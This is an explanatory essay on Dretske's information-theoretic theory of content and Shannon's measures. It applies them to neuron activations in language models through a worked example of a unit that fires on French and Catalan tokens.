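# Information-theoretic theories of content and the activations of neural networks

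## Signals, information and what a network's activations are

Information-theoretic theories of content are attempts to explain how one thing can be about another in terms of the probabilities that connect them. A fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank because the position of its needle depends on the petrol. On these theories, a thought comes to be about a dog in roughly the same way. The best-known theory is that of Fred Dretske (1932–2013), an American philosopher who had trained as an electrical engineer. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he applied Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication to knowledge and belief.

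Artificial neural networks give these theories a new subject. A trained network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and researchers often describe a single number as standing for French text, a dog's snout, or a curve. Anyone who has a network's files can read every number in it exactly, whereas activity in a brain is much harder to measure. But the numbers are not labeled, so a theory is needed to determine whether a number carries information about French or "French" is just a convenient name for it.

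### Natural signs

Smoke in a forest means fire, and twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years. The philosopher Paul Grice called this natural meaning and distinguished it from the meaning of words in a 1957 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that the two differ in whether they allow falsehood. Colleen's spots can naturally mean measles only if she has measles, but the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even if she doesn't. Natural meaning also depends on background conditions. Twelve rings mean twelve years only if conditions were normal, because a tree may grow no new ring in a year of very bad weather. Similarly, a fuel gauge is a sign of fuel only if the needle isn't stuck.

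Tree rings are a sign of a tree's age whether or not anyone interprets them. Gökel (2018), in *The Trouble of Misrepresantation in Dretske's Information-Theoretic Account*, explains that Dretske thought people who regard information as a product of minds have confused it with Grice's non-natural meaning, which depends on a speaker's intentions. In Dretske's view, information existed before minds did, and minds developed out of it.

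On this view, something is a sign because it lawfully depends on what it signifies. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the example of a thermometer in a 72°F room next to another room that is also at 72°F. The reading carries information about the first room because it would have been different had that room been colder. It carries none about the second room, even though the temperatures match. Similarly, a ringing telephone carries the information that somebody has dialled its number, but none about another telephone that happens to be ringing at the same time.

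Causal theories of content hope to explain thought in terms of natural signs like these. If a brain state occurs because a dog is in view, it is a sign of dogs without any dictionary or convention. An older theory held that thoughts resemble their objects as pictures do. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper began the recent work on causal theories, objected that a photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, and is a photograph of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera. Causal theories, however, have difficulty explaining error. A fox at dusk can also cause the "dog" state, and a thought, unlike smoke, can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed way to separate the causes that fix a state's content from those that merely trigger the state.

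### How much information, and which

Dependence comes in degrees, and communication theory provides ways to measure it. The standard account is Shannon and Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), in which Shannon set out the mathematics and Weaver wrote an introduction for non-specialists.

The simplest measure is surprisal. An event with probability p has a surprisal of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In Dretske's example, rolling a three on a die reduces six equally likely possibilities to one and so generates log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. The logarithm makes information add up. One on-off relay has two states and three relays have eight, but it is natural to want three relays to hold three times as much information as one, and they do, since log₂ 8 = 3 and log₂ 2 = 1.

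Entropy is the average surprisal of a source, with each possible event weighted by its probability. It measures how uncertain one is, on average, before an event occurs. Shannon gives the example of a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, so the entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. If all four letters were equally likely, it would be 2 bits, the maximum for four letters.

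A signal should reduce that uncertainty, and the next measure gives the size of the reduction. Shannon imagines a channel that sends 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and noise that flips one digit in a hundred. It is tempting to put the rate of transmission at 990 bits a second. But the receiver does not know which ten digits are wrong, and the same reckoning would credit a channel of pure noise with 500 bits a second, since half the digits would match by luck. The proper correction is the equivocation, the average uncertainty about what was sent that remains once the signal has arrived. A receiver who gets a 1 can put the probability that the sender sent a 1 at 0.99 and the probability of a 0 at 0.01. The entropy of that pair is 0.081 bits, or 81 bits over a thousand digits, and so the channel transmits 1,000 − 81 = 919 bits a second. The general formula is

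mutual information = entropy of the source − equivocation.

It comes out the same whichever of the two variables one treats as the source.

Mutual information is an average over everything that the source might send and everything that might arrive. Pointwise mutual information concerns one signal and one state of the source:

pointwise mutual information = log₂ [ P(state given signal) / P(state) ].

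In Shannon's channel, receiving a 1 raises the probability that the sender sent a 1 from 0.5 to 0.99, which gives log₂ 1.98, or about 0.99 bits. It lowers the probability that the sender sent a 0 from 0.5 to 0.01, which gives −5.64 bits. A positive value means that the signal has made the state more likely, a negative value means less likely, and zero means no change. The average of the two values, weighted by 0.99 and 0.01, is 0.919 bits per digit, which is again the mutual information.

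None of these averages identifies what was sent. Weaver warned that information in the technical sense is different from meaning. If a source must choose between two equally likely messages, one of them the King James Bible and the other the word "Yes", the choice amounts to one bit. Similarly, a channel that always turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 has the same mutual information as one that transmits every digit unchanged, although each digit received indicates the opposite of what it would in the unchanged channel. This is because mutual information depends only on how strongly the input and output are statistically related, not on what they are. Dretske observed that one can average the amounts of information in the message that his grandmother has had a stroke and the message that his daughter is getting married, but not the news itself.

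Dretske kept the conditional probabilities from which the theory's averages are calculated. The probability of a state of affairs given a particular signal is a fact about an individual event. He defined a signal's content by this probability and required certainty, so a gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if, given the reading, the probability of petrol is one. Isaac (2018) starts from the same theory but works with degrees of probability. He draws on Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher, which used the weight of evidence that an intercepted string gave to one reading over others, and argues that standard information theory alone can provide a theory of content for natural signs. Pointwise mutual information looks like a promising start because it can be calculated for a single signal. However, it assigns a number to every state the signal bears on, so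 a further rule has to pick one of those states as the content.

### Layers, activations and features

A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Most of what follows concerns language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token and passes the list through a series of layers. A typical layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple function to each sum (one common choice replaces every negative number with zero), and passes the results on. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

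Each place in a layer's list is a unit, or neuron. A unit's activation is the number it outputs on a given token, and the whole list for one layer is the activation vector. Researchers often treat this vector as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of units, such as two parts of one to one part of another. Loosely speaking, a unit fires when its activation is above zero.

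The word "feature" is used in two senses. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, by a philosopher of cognitive science, collects examples from two influential papers on the inner workings of networks. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues mostly used the word for parts of the network, which weights connect to one another. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly used it for things in the picture that a neuron responds to, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Both papers sometimes use the other sense. The essay recommends an old distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation, which is inside the system, and its content, which is what the vehicle represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. It is clearest to keep "feature" for a property of the input that activations may track, and to call the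 vehicle a unit, an activation or a direction. "The token is French" is then a feature, and calling it one leaves open whether some unit has it as its content.

Two tools connect features with activations. One is the probe, a small classifier. Researchers run the network on labelled inputs, such as French and non-French text, record the activation vectors, and train the probe to predict the label from the vector. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used linear classifiers this way in 2016, and linear probes are still the usual kind. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. A sparse probe, used in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), is limited to a few units, so its success points to particular places in the layer. Either kind of probe shows that the label can be recovered from the activations, but the network itself may not use that information.

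A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It is a second, much smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a longer list in which nearly all the entries are zero, and to rebuild the original vector from that list. Each entry has its own direction in the activation space. After training, a researcher looks up the inputs on which an entry is above zero and tries to name what they share. The list is longer than the vector because a layer may store more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

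### The language unit

Units that respond to particular languages are well studied. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists single neurons that matter in a language task, including one in layer 26 described as "French connectors or conjunctions", which has a perfect score of 1.000 for how cleanly it separates one class of inputs from the rest. To find such neurons, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses a method that Tang and colleagues published in 2024. For each neuron, the method finds the share of each language's tokens on which the neuron is above zero, then calculates the entropy of these shares across the languages. Neurons with entropy in the lowest 1 per cent count as language-specific, although several languages may share one of these neurons.

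An invented unit is a useful example because every number is known. Suppose someone runs a language model on a million tokens and counts how often one unit fires on tokens of each language.

| Language of the token | Tokens | Unit fires | Unit does not fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Catalan | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Other | 980,000 | 0 | 980,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 990,000 |

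Of the 10,000 firings, 9,000 fall on French tokens, so P(French given firing) is 0.9. Of the 10,000 French tokens, the unit fires on 9,000, so P(firing given French) is also 0.9. The two are equal only because there happen to be as many French tokens as firings. We would use the first to judge whether a token is French after seeing the unit fire, and the second to predict whether the unit will fire on a token we know is French. Tang's method starts from probabilities of the second kind.

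Shannon's quantities can be calculated from the same table. A French token has a probability of 0.01 and therefore a surprisal of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. The language of a token, taken as French, Catalan or other, has an entropy of only 0.161 bits, since 98 tokens in 100 are "other". Once one knows whether the unit fired, 0.090 bits of uncertainty remain on average. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.071 bits per token. This average is small, even though the unit picks out French well, because there is little to learn about most tokens. The pointwise figures for a single firing are much larger. The firing multiplies the probability of French by 90, from 0.01 to 0.9, which is log₂ 90 = 6.49 bits, and the probability of Catalan by 10, from 0.01 to 0.1, which is 3.32 bits.

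A researcher who sampled the firings to find out what information they carry would see French nine times in ten and would probably label the unit "French". But given a firing, the probability of French is less than one, while the probability of "French or Catalan" is exactly one. The probability of "not Japanese" is also one if the other tokens include Japanese ones. The thousand firings on Catalan tokens are mistakes if the content is "French", but they are correct if it is "French or Catalan", in which case the unit makes no mistakes.

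## Dretske's requirement of probability one and the Xerox principle

### The definition and its conditions

Dretske's definition has two halves. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F, given r and k) = 1, and P(s is F, given k alone) < 1.

Here s is something at the source, such as a petrol tank, and F is a property it may have, such as not being empty. The letter k stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. In Dretske's chess example, a player is told that the opponent's knight is not on one square. If the player already knows that the knight could only be on that square or one other, the message also carries the information that it is on the other. A player without that knowledge learns only that the knight is not on the first square.

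Dretske's definition of information mentions k, what the receiver already knows, which looks circular because he wanted to define knowledge in terms of information. He answered that k can be removed step by step. Whatever the receiver knew beforehand came from earlier signals, to which the same definition applies, until we reach a signal that depends on no prior knowledge. Scarantino writes in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that he knows of nobody who has worked this out in detail. *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, from The Informational Turn, offers a simpler way to avoid the circularity. If a peanut is under one of three shells and a player lifts two empty ones, we can treat the two liftings together as a single signal that the peanut is under the third. This suits neural networks, because it is unclear what a layer could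 know, but we can easily treat several activations as one signal.

The second half of the definition excludes anything that was already certain. No signal carries the information that 7 is prime, because that had a probability of one before any signal arrived. The Informational Turn accepts this for logic and mathematics but objects that no signal could then carry the information that the morning star is the evening star, which seems informative. The restriction is less of a problem for a network that does arithmetic than it might seem, because a unit that fires on prime numbers can still carry the information that the number in the prompt is prime. The prompt might have contained a different number, so this was not certain beforehand.

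Like Grice's natural meaning, information in this sense is always true. Dretske remarked that misinformation is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But a signal doesn't carry information just because it happens to be right. If a clock's battery died at 6:30 p.m. and somebody looks at it at 6:30 p.m. the next day, the clock is right. Yet the probability that it is 6:30 p.m., given that the clock shows 6:30 p.m., is only 1 in 1,440, because a day has 1,440 minutes.

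The dependence must also be lawful, like the thermometer's dependence on its own room. Dretske imagines a world in which all spheres happen to be plastic. A brain state that depends on an object's being spherical carries the information that the object is a sphere, but not that it is plastic, because the brain state would be the same if the sphere were made of something else. Similarly, suppose that all the French and Catalan text in a sample came from newspapers. In that sample, the language unit would fire only on newspaper text, but it would not carry the information that the text came from a newspaper, since the same sentences in a letter would also make it fire. So the probabilities in the definition cannot simply be the frequencies in whatever sample we have.

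Finally, the probabilities are relative to fixed background conditions, which Dretske called channel conditions. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, or a prankster could interfere with its leads. If we counted every such possibility as noise, no instrument would carry any information, just as no room would be empty if we counted dust and air as contents. Dretske therefore gives these possibilities a probability of zero, though he admits that the choice of which conditions to treat as stable is somewhat pragmatic. In a trained network, the obvious candidates for channel conditions are the fixed weights and working hardware. Scarantino grants that a doorbell's wiring may count as a channel condition, but points out that children ring doorbells and run away. Because such pranks are an ordinary cause of ringing, a ring does not make it certain that there is a visitor at the door.

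### What a firing of the language unit carries

A firing of the language unit makes it only 0.9 probable that the token is French, so no firing carries that information, not even the 9,000 firings on French tokens. Each firing instead carries the information that the token is French or Catalan, which has a probability of 0.02 before the firing and 1 after it.

The 1,000 French tokens on which the unit stays silent make no difference, because the definition depends only on what is true when the signal occurs. Silence, treated as a signal, carries no information about which language the token is in, because French, Catalan and other languages all remain possible. It does lower the probability of French from 0.01 to about 0.001.

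Suppose the unit fires once more, on a Portuguese token. The probability of "French or Catalan" given a firing becomes 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, so the unit now carries only "French, Catalan or Portuguese". Each further language the unit fires on, even once, lengthens the list. Once it has fired on every language in the source, a firing carries nothing about language, even if nearly nine in ten firings are still on French tokens.

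For somebody with the background knowledge that a document contains no Catalan, a firing of the original unit does carry the information that the token is French, despite the unit's errors. But we could hardly treat the absence of Catalan as a channel condition for all one million tokens, since one in a hundred is Catalan.

### Why nothing less than one

Dretske gave three arguments for requiring a probability of one, though few researchers would drop a label because of one firing in 10,001. The simplest concerns conjunction. Suppose that a probability of 0.9 were enough. A signal could then make it 0.91 probable that s is F and 0.91 probable that s is G, and so carry both pieces of information, without carrying the information that s is both F and G. If the two properties are independent given the signal, the probability that s has both is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.828, and it can be as low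 as 0.82 if s always has at least one of them. Dretske found it unacceptable that a signal could carry each of two pieces of information but not the two together.

In *Probability and information*, a 1983 reply in the same journal issue, Patrick Suppes treats this as an ordinary fact about probability, not an objection. He thinks we are right to doubt a conclusion more when it depends on more premises. This seems correct if information comes in degrees, but the argument does count against anyone who sets a threshold below one and then says without qualification that a signal carries a piece of information. For instance, if an activation vector makes each of ten independent features 0.91 probable, the probability that all ten are present is only 0.39. A researcher who describes the input with all ten labels is therefore more likely than not to be wrong about at least one.

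Dretske also argues that any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the connection between information and knowledge. If somebody draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, the probability that it is red is 0.94. But nobody can know that it is red just from knowing what was in the bag, so he sees no reason to suppose that they have the information that it is red. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would not help, because the same problem would arise with 96 red balls and 4 white ones. Dretske makes the same point about a lottery with a million tickets.

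This argument depends on the premise that anyone who has the information that something is so is in a position to know it. Suppes does not discuss the bag, but he gives everyday cases of having information without knowledge. When his lawyer is on holiday, the lawyer's office has information about where he is, though nobody there knows exactly where. An estate agent has partial and merely probable information about houses for sale, and neither party to the conversation finds that odd. On this usage, someone who draws from the bag has some information about the ball's colour but does not know the colour. Dretske could reply that he was defining the kind of information that gives knowledge, in which case the disagreement is partly about the purpose of the theory.

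Suppes's examples from science are harder to dismiss. Loewer's review of Dretske's book had illustrated the definition with a Geiger counter whose click carries the information that there was an alpha ray. Suppes called the example artificial, because no counter in a complicated experiment is 100 per cent efficient, and physicists expect some false alarms and some misses. He thought it would be absurd to conclude that such an experiment conveys no information. Misses are no problem for Dretske, for the same reason that the 1,000 French tokens on which the language unit is silent are no problem. If a counter misses half the alpha rays, each click could still carry the information that there was one. False alarms are a problem, because if even one click in ten thousand comes from background, the probability of an alpha ray given a click is below one, and the click doesn't carry that information.

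Measurements of continuous quantities raise a different difficulty. Dretske had written that nobody hesitates to say that a boiler attendant who looks at the pressure gauge knows the pressure. Suppes answered that this plainly contradicts the theory of error, which Simpson, Lagrange, Laplace and Gauss developed from the eighteenth century on. The attendant can know at most the reading. Channel conditions do not help, because they exclude malfunctions such as a broken spring, while the theory of error deals with errors that remain when nothing has malfunctioned and that have no identifiable cause.

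The gauge can carry the information that the pressure lies within some range of the reading only if its errors have a maximum size. Physicists commonly assume that errors follow a normal distribution, which sets no maximum. About 5 per cent of readings are then more than two standard errors out, and about 0.3 per cent are more than three. No finite range around the reading has a probability of exactly one, so the gauge carries no such information, however good it is.

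### Copies of copies

The remaining argument matters most for a system made of layers. Dretske held that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. He called this the Xerox principle, after the photocopier, because a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. For example, the sound that reaches someone's ears carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that somebody is pressing the button, so the sound carries the information that somebody is pressing the button. Dretske thought that information could not flow without this principle.

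At probability one, the principle is easy to prove. If C never occurs without B, and B never occurs without A, then C never occurs without A. With a lower threshold, the proof fails. Suppose that P(B given C) and P(A given B) are both 0.91. Then

P(A given C) = P(A given B and C) × 0.91 + P(A given C without B) × 0.09.

The first term depends on whether C makes any difference to A once B is settled. If it makes none, then P(A given B and C) = P(A given B), and B "screens off" C from A in the sense defined in LessWrong's *Screening off*. The first term is then 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.828. The second term can be anything from 0 to 0.09, depending on how often A occurs when C does but B does not. So the two links guarantee a probability of only 0.828, below the 0.9 threshold that each link passes on its own. With ten such links in a row, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.39.

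Without screening off, there is no guarantee at all. A later unit might fire on just 100 tokens, all of them Catalan, 90 of which also make the language unit fire. Given that the later unit fires, the probability that the language unit fires is 0.9, and given that the language unit fires, the probability of French is 0.9. But given that the later unit fires, the probability of French is zero. The two units fire together only on tokens that are exceptions to the language unit's usual pattern. One can build the same kind of case with any probability below one for each link.

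Suppes replied that what Dretske called a failure of transitivity is merely a decay of information, which we should expect, since people make errors when they copy and we allow for them. This is a good description of the case with screening off, where a probability of 0.91 becomes one between 0.828 and 0.918, so it may fall but need not. It does not fit the Catalan case, where two strong links together make it certain that the token is not French. Requiring only that each link raise a probability does not help either. Roche and Shogenji explain in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* that E can confirm one hypothesis, and that hypothesis can confirm a second, without E confirming the second. They look for extra conditions that make confirmation transitive, and their approach is based on screening off.

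### From layer to layer

Information theory makes Suppes's idea of decay precise in the data processing inequality. Suppose that U affects X, and X affects Y, and that Y depends on U only through X, so that X screens off Y from U. This is called a Markov chain, and for any such chain, as Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, state it,

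mutual information of U and Y ≤ mutual information of U and X.

In other words, processing X cannot increase the information it provides about U. A stronger result holds for some noisy steps. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) describes a contraction coefficient, which limits how much of the information can survive a given step. When the coefficient is below one, the step always loses some information.

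The inequality is the graded counterpart of the Xerox principle, but applying the two to the same step can give very different results. Suppose that a second unit copies the language unit imperfectly. It fires on 9,000 of the language unit's 10,000 firings and on 1,000 of the 990,000 tokens that leave the language unit silent, and its errors are random. When the copy fires, the probability that the token is French is 0.81, that it is Catalan 0.09, and that it is in another language 0.10. The mutual information with the token's language drops from 0.071 to 0.058 bits, a loss of less than a fifth. By Dretske's standard, however, the copy no longer carries the information that the token is French or Catalan, since the probability of that is now 0.90 rather than 1, and it carries no other information about language.

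In a real network, the data processing inequality applies to whole layers. Each layer depends on the text only through what the layer before it passes on for all the tokens, so no layer as a whole can have more information about the text than the layer before it. This does not hold for single units. Suppose another unit in the same layer as the language unit fires on all Catalan tokens and nothing else. A unit in the next layer that fires when the language unit fires and the Catalan unit does not would fire on 9,000 tokens, all of them French. It would carry the information that the token is French, which neither earlier unit carries alone. The information is not new, because the two earlier activations carried it jointly. So finding a clean French unit late in a network does not show that information about French first arose there.

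The Xerox principle, by contrast, applies to single units and needs no assumption about screening off. If a unit in layer 20 fires only when a certain unit in layer 10 does, and the layer 10 unit fires only on French or Catalan tokens, then the layer 20 unit carries the information that the token is French or Catalan, whatever else feeds into it. Both conditions must hold with probability one.

A common kind of language model may lose no information about its prompt, even over dozens of layers. *Quantum information theory* describes lost information as gone for good, so any losses could add up from layer to layer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) concerns the map from prompts to hidden states, the activation vectors inside the model. A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text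 Optimization* (2026) summarises a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that this map is almost surely injective for decoder-only language models, in which each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. "Almost surely" means that the exceptions have probability zero when the starting weights come from a continuous random distribution. The proof treats weights and activations as real numbers, whereas computers store them with limited precision.

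If no two prompts share a hidden state, the hidden state determines the prompt. By Dretske's definition, it then carries all the information about the prompt's wording that was not certain beforehand, including that the prompt is in French and that its third word has five letters. The state meets the requirement of probability one for all of these facts, so the requirement does little to show what a particular state is about. The interesting differences are between single units or directions, which lose information, but the requirement is hard for them to meet.

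### Whether anything meets the condition

Dretske foresaw the objection that few or no conditional probabilities equal one, so nothing would ever carry information, and he relied on channel conditions to answer it. Many philosophers have found this answer unsatisfactory. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, lists critics from Suppes in 1983 to Scarantino and Piccinini in 2010, and adds that one event rarely, if ever, raises the probability of another to one. If 60 per cent of As occur with Bs, we still seem able to learn about Bs from As.

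Scarantino calls this the Stringency Problem and argues that Dretske made it worse. Later in the 1981 book, Dretske explained that by a probability of one he meant a lawful regularity that rules out the signal when s is not F. On that reading, a perfect correlation must also be backed by a law, and strict laws hold everywhere and mention no particular individuals. Few doorbells or alarm calls could meet that standard. In 1988 Dretske required only some condition, lawful or not, that explains why the correlation persists. But he still required the correlation to be perfect, which Scarantino considers the real problem. Most critics have moved to theories on which a signal need only change the probability of what it is about.

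Ben Baker (2021), in *Natural Information, Factivity and Nomicity*, defends the stricter view that information is both factive (always true) and nomic (dependent on laws). He argues that those who gave up factivity to escape the Stringency Problem were mistaken, because the strictness comes from the requirement of lawfulness.

The language unit shows that the requirement that information be true can be separated from the requirement of a perfect correlation. A firing could count as carrying the information that the token is French whenever the token is French. Nine thousand firings would then carry it and a thousand would not, so information would always be true without a perfect correlation. The requirement of a lawful connection excludes this rule, because the same kind of firing also occurs on Catalan. An imperfect correlation is therefore not by itself a reason to allow false information.

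Baker still wants to keep the laws. His dissertation, *Cognition In Nature*, proposes to deal with strictness through a more precise understanding of natural laws and "law-like invariance". This seems the right place to look, since many of the regularities that scientists rely on hold only within a range of conditions. Such a regularity could support a probability of one inside its range without holding everywhere. But it would not justify labelling the language unit "French", because the unit fires on Catalan in the same conditions in which we observed it firing on French. At most, it would let us keep the label "French or Catalan" even if strange inputs outside the range also made the unit fire.

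Baker also holds that information does not by itself determine the cognitive or biological content of a process. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) likewise treats natural information as lawful covariation that needs no cognitive system, and argues that it does not explain how a system comes to use a state as being about something. If that is right, a theory of information can be strict, since a unit that carries only the information "French or Catalan" might still come to have "French" as its content for some other reason.

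A remaining problem is the reference class, the set of cases over which a probability is calculated. For the language unit, "French or Catalan" has a probability of one among the million tokens in the table, but perhaps not among all the texts that the model might be given. Baker thinks this problem is separate from strictness and that no theory of natural information can solve it on its own.

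## Where the probabilities come from in a deterministic network

Once a network is trained, its weights are fixed, so the same text produces the same activation in every unit each time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. A chatbot can give two answers to the same question because the program picks the next token at random after the layers have computed their activations, and that token then becomes part of the next input. For any complete text, the probability that the language unit fires on the last token is therefore either 0 or 1, so the 0.9 that we calculated for French cannot come from the network alone.

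### From the activation back to the text

Theories of information ask how probable a state of the world is given the signal. For a network, this means reasoning backwards from the activation to the text, whereas the probabilities of 0 and 1 run forwards. Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

P(text given activation) = P(activation given text) × P(text) / P(activation).

P(text) is the source distribution, the probability of each text before we observe the activation. P(activation given text) is 1 for texts that produce the activation and 0 for all others, so applying the rule means crossing out every text that does not produce the activation and scaling up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one. The network determines which texts we cross out, and the relative probabilities of the rest depend only on the source.

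Even the unit's firing rate on French depends on the source. Each French token, in its context, either makes the unit fire or doesn't, and 0.9 is the share that do. If the unit didn't fire on French recipes, a sample with more recipes would give a lower rate.

Suppose the sample had contained ten times as much Catalan, 100,000 tokens, and correspondingly less text in other languages. The unit would still fire on one Catalan token in ten, so it would fire on 10,000 Catalan tokens and 9,000 French ones.

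| | Original source | Ten times as much Catalan |
|---|---|---|
| P(French) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| P(Catalan) | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| P(French given firing) | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| P(Catalan given firing) | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| P(French or Catalan given firing) | 1 | 1 |
| Pointwise mutual information, firing and French | 6.49 bits | 5.57 bits |
| Pointwise mutual information, firing and Catalan | 3.32 bits | 2.40 bits |
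| Mutual information, unit and language | 0.071 bits | 0.084 bits |

The network has not changed, but a researcher who sampled the unit's firings would now see slightly more Catalan than French and might well label the unit "Catalan". The mutual information rises, even though the unit has become a worse guide to French, because a token's language is now more uncertain, with an entropy of 0.55 bits instead of 0.16. Both pointwise figures fall by 0.93 bits because firings are 1.9 times as common as before. The gap between them stays at 3.17 bits because it depends only on the unit's firing rates for the two languages.

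### Which inputs are possible

Reweighting cannot change the probability of "French or Catalan" from one, because every text that remains after the crossing-out is in one of those languages, and reweighting does not bring back any of the others. Dretske's definition also requires that the probability was below one beforehand, which holds if some possible text is in another language. Probability-one information therefore depends only on which inputs are possible, meaning those with a probability above zero, while graded information also depends on how common they are.

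This is why one can restate Dretske's theory without numbers. *The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) translates his definition into modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. It uses the translation to explain channel conditions and "relevant alternatives", the possibilities that a signal has to exclude.

As a result, the information that a firing carries changes abruptly when a possibility is eliminated. A firing carries the information that the token is French if the source contains no Catalan, but not if one token in a billion is Catalan, although the mutual information is nearly the same for both sources.

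It is also hard to decide which inputs count as possible for a language model. Anyone can type any string of tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Some of that gibberish very probably makes the language unit fire. If every string counts as possible, a firing may carry no information about language, so a defender of probability-one information has to explain why the gibberish should be excluded.

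### Frequencies, tendencies and degrees of belief

Loewer (1983), in *Information and belief*, challenged Dretske over what kind of probability his definition uses. Our table uses frequencies, which anyone can count, but frequencies include coincidences, such as all the spheres happening to be plastic. In a similar example of Dretske's, all of Herman's children, including Alice, happen to have measles. A short comment on it, *Nomic dependencies & contrary-to-fact conditionals*, argues that we must specify the condition carefully. The same point applies if Alice is an only child. She has measles, but the condition is only that she is Herman's child and doesn't include her having measles.

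Propensities look more suitable. A propensity is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay within a year. Propensities are objective and governed by laws, but they run from causes to effects. A glass that falls off a table has a tendency to break, but a broken glass has no tendency to have fallen. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 1985 that propensities therefore cannot be probabilities, because Bayes' rule lets us invert any conditional probability. The objection applies to a network too. A text can make the unit fire, but a firing cannot tend to make the text French, because the text existed before the network ran.

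One can reply that the tendency belongs to a larger arrangement, which first produces a text and then runs the network on it. This arrangement might have a tendency of 0.009 to produce a French token on which the unit fires, and of 0.010 to produce any token on which it fires. Dividing the first by the second gives a probability of 0.9 that the token is French given that the unit fires, without any tendency running backwards from the firing to the text. This works if a computer draws texts at random from a stored collection. It is much less clear that the people who type into a chatbot have a fixed tendency to produce French.

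The objection is less serious for probability-one information. Saying that a firing makes "French or Catalan" certain means that no possible text in another language makes the unit fire, which is a claim about how the unit responds to texts. Dretske explains probability one in the same way, as a lawful regularity that rules out the signal when the state is absent. The claim that French is 0.9 probable given a firing cannot be restated as a claim about how the unit responds to texts, so graded theories need a source distribution in a way that Dretske's theory does not.

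If the probabilities are degrees of belief, inverting them is easy, because Bayes' rule describes how a reasonable person responds to evidence. The 0.9 is how confident someone who knows the table should be when they see the unit fire. But this makes information depend on a believer, and Dretske held that information existed before there were any minds. If the beliefs are the researcher's, the same firing carries different information for two researchers who expect different amounts of Catalan. If they are the model's, the theory is circular, because it uses beliefs, which are already about things, to explain how the model's internal states come to be about anything.

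Kraemer (2015), in *Natural probabilistic information*, argues that Dretske's theory does not allow a signal's content to include a probability. A firing could not, for example, carry the information that the token is 90 per cent likely to be French. That would require an objective probability that a certain probability is 0.9, and Kraemer finds such second-order probabilities implausible. He concludes that only sequences of natural signs carry probabilistic information. This suits a deterministic network, because the 0.9 describes a long run of firings rather than any single one.

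### Choosing the reference class

Even if we take the probabilities to be frequencies, we have to choose which texts to count. In the archive of a Catalan newspaper, with a hundred Catalan tokens for every French one, the probability of French given a firing would be 0.08. In a test set of French and English, it would be 1, and a researcher who used only that test set would conclude that the unit never makes a mistake. The same firing can belong to both sets of texts, and to the original million tokens too.

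For a language model, the main candidates are the text it trained on, the text its users enter, and the examples a researcher has collected, often in equal numbers for each label. The training text is a good choice for explaining why the unit exists, since training adjusted the weights more often in response to common kinds of text than to rare ones. To draw a conclusion from a firing in today's conversation, we need the frequencies of current use. The right choice seems to depend on the question, as one would expect if Baker is right about this problem.

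### The dispute over binning

Measuring the information in whole layers raised a separate difficulty. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby tracked the mutual information between each layer and the input as a small network learned to sort patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes. All 4,096 patterns were equally likely, so the source distribution was known. Each hidden unit applied tanh, an S-shaped function whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical.

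Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported two phases of training. In the fitting phase, the layers gained information about both the input and the correct output. In the longer compression phase that followed, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby suggested that this loss helps networks do well on data they have not seen, because it discards details irrelevant to the task.

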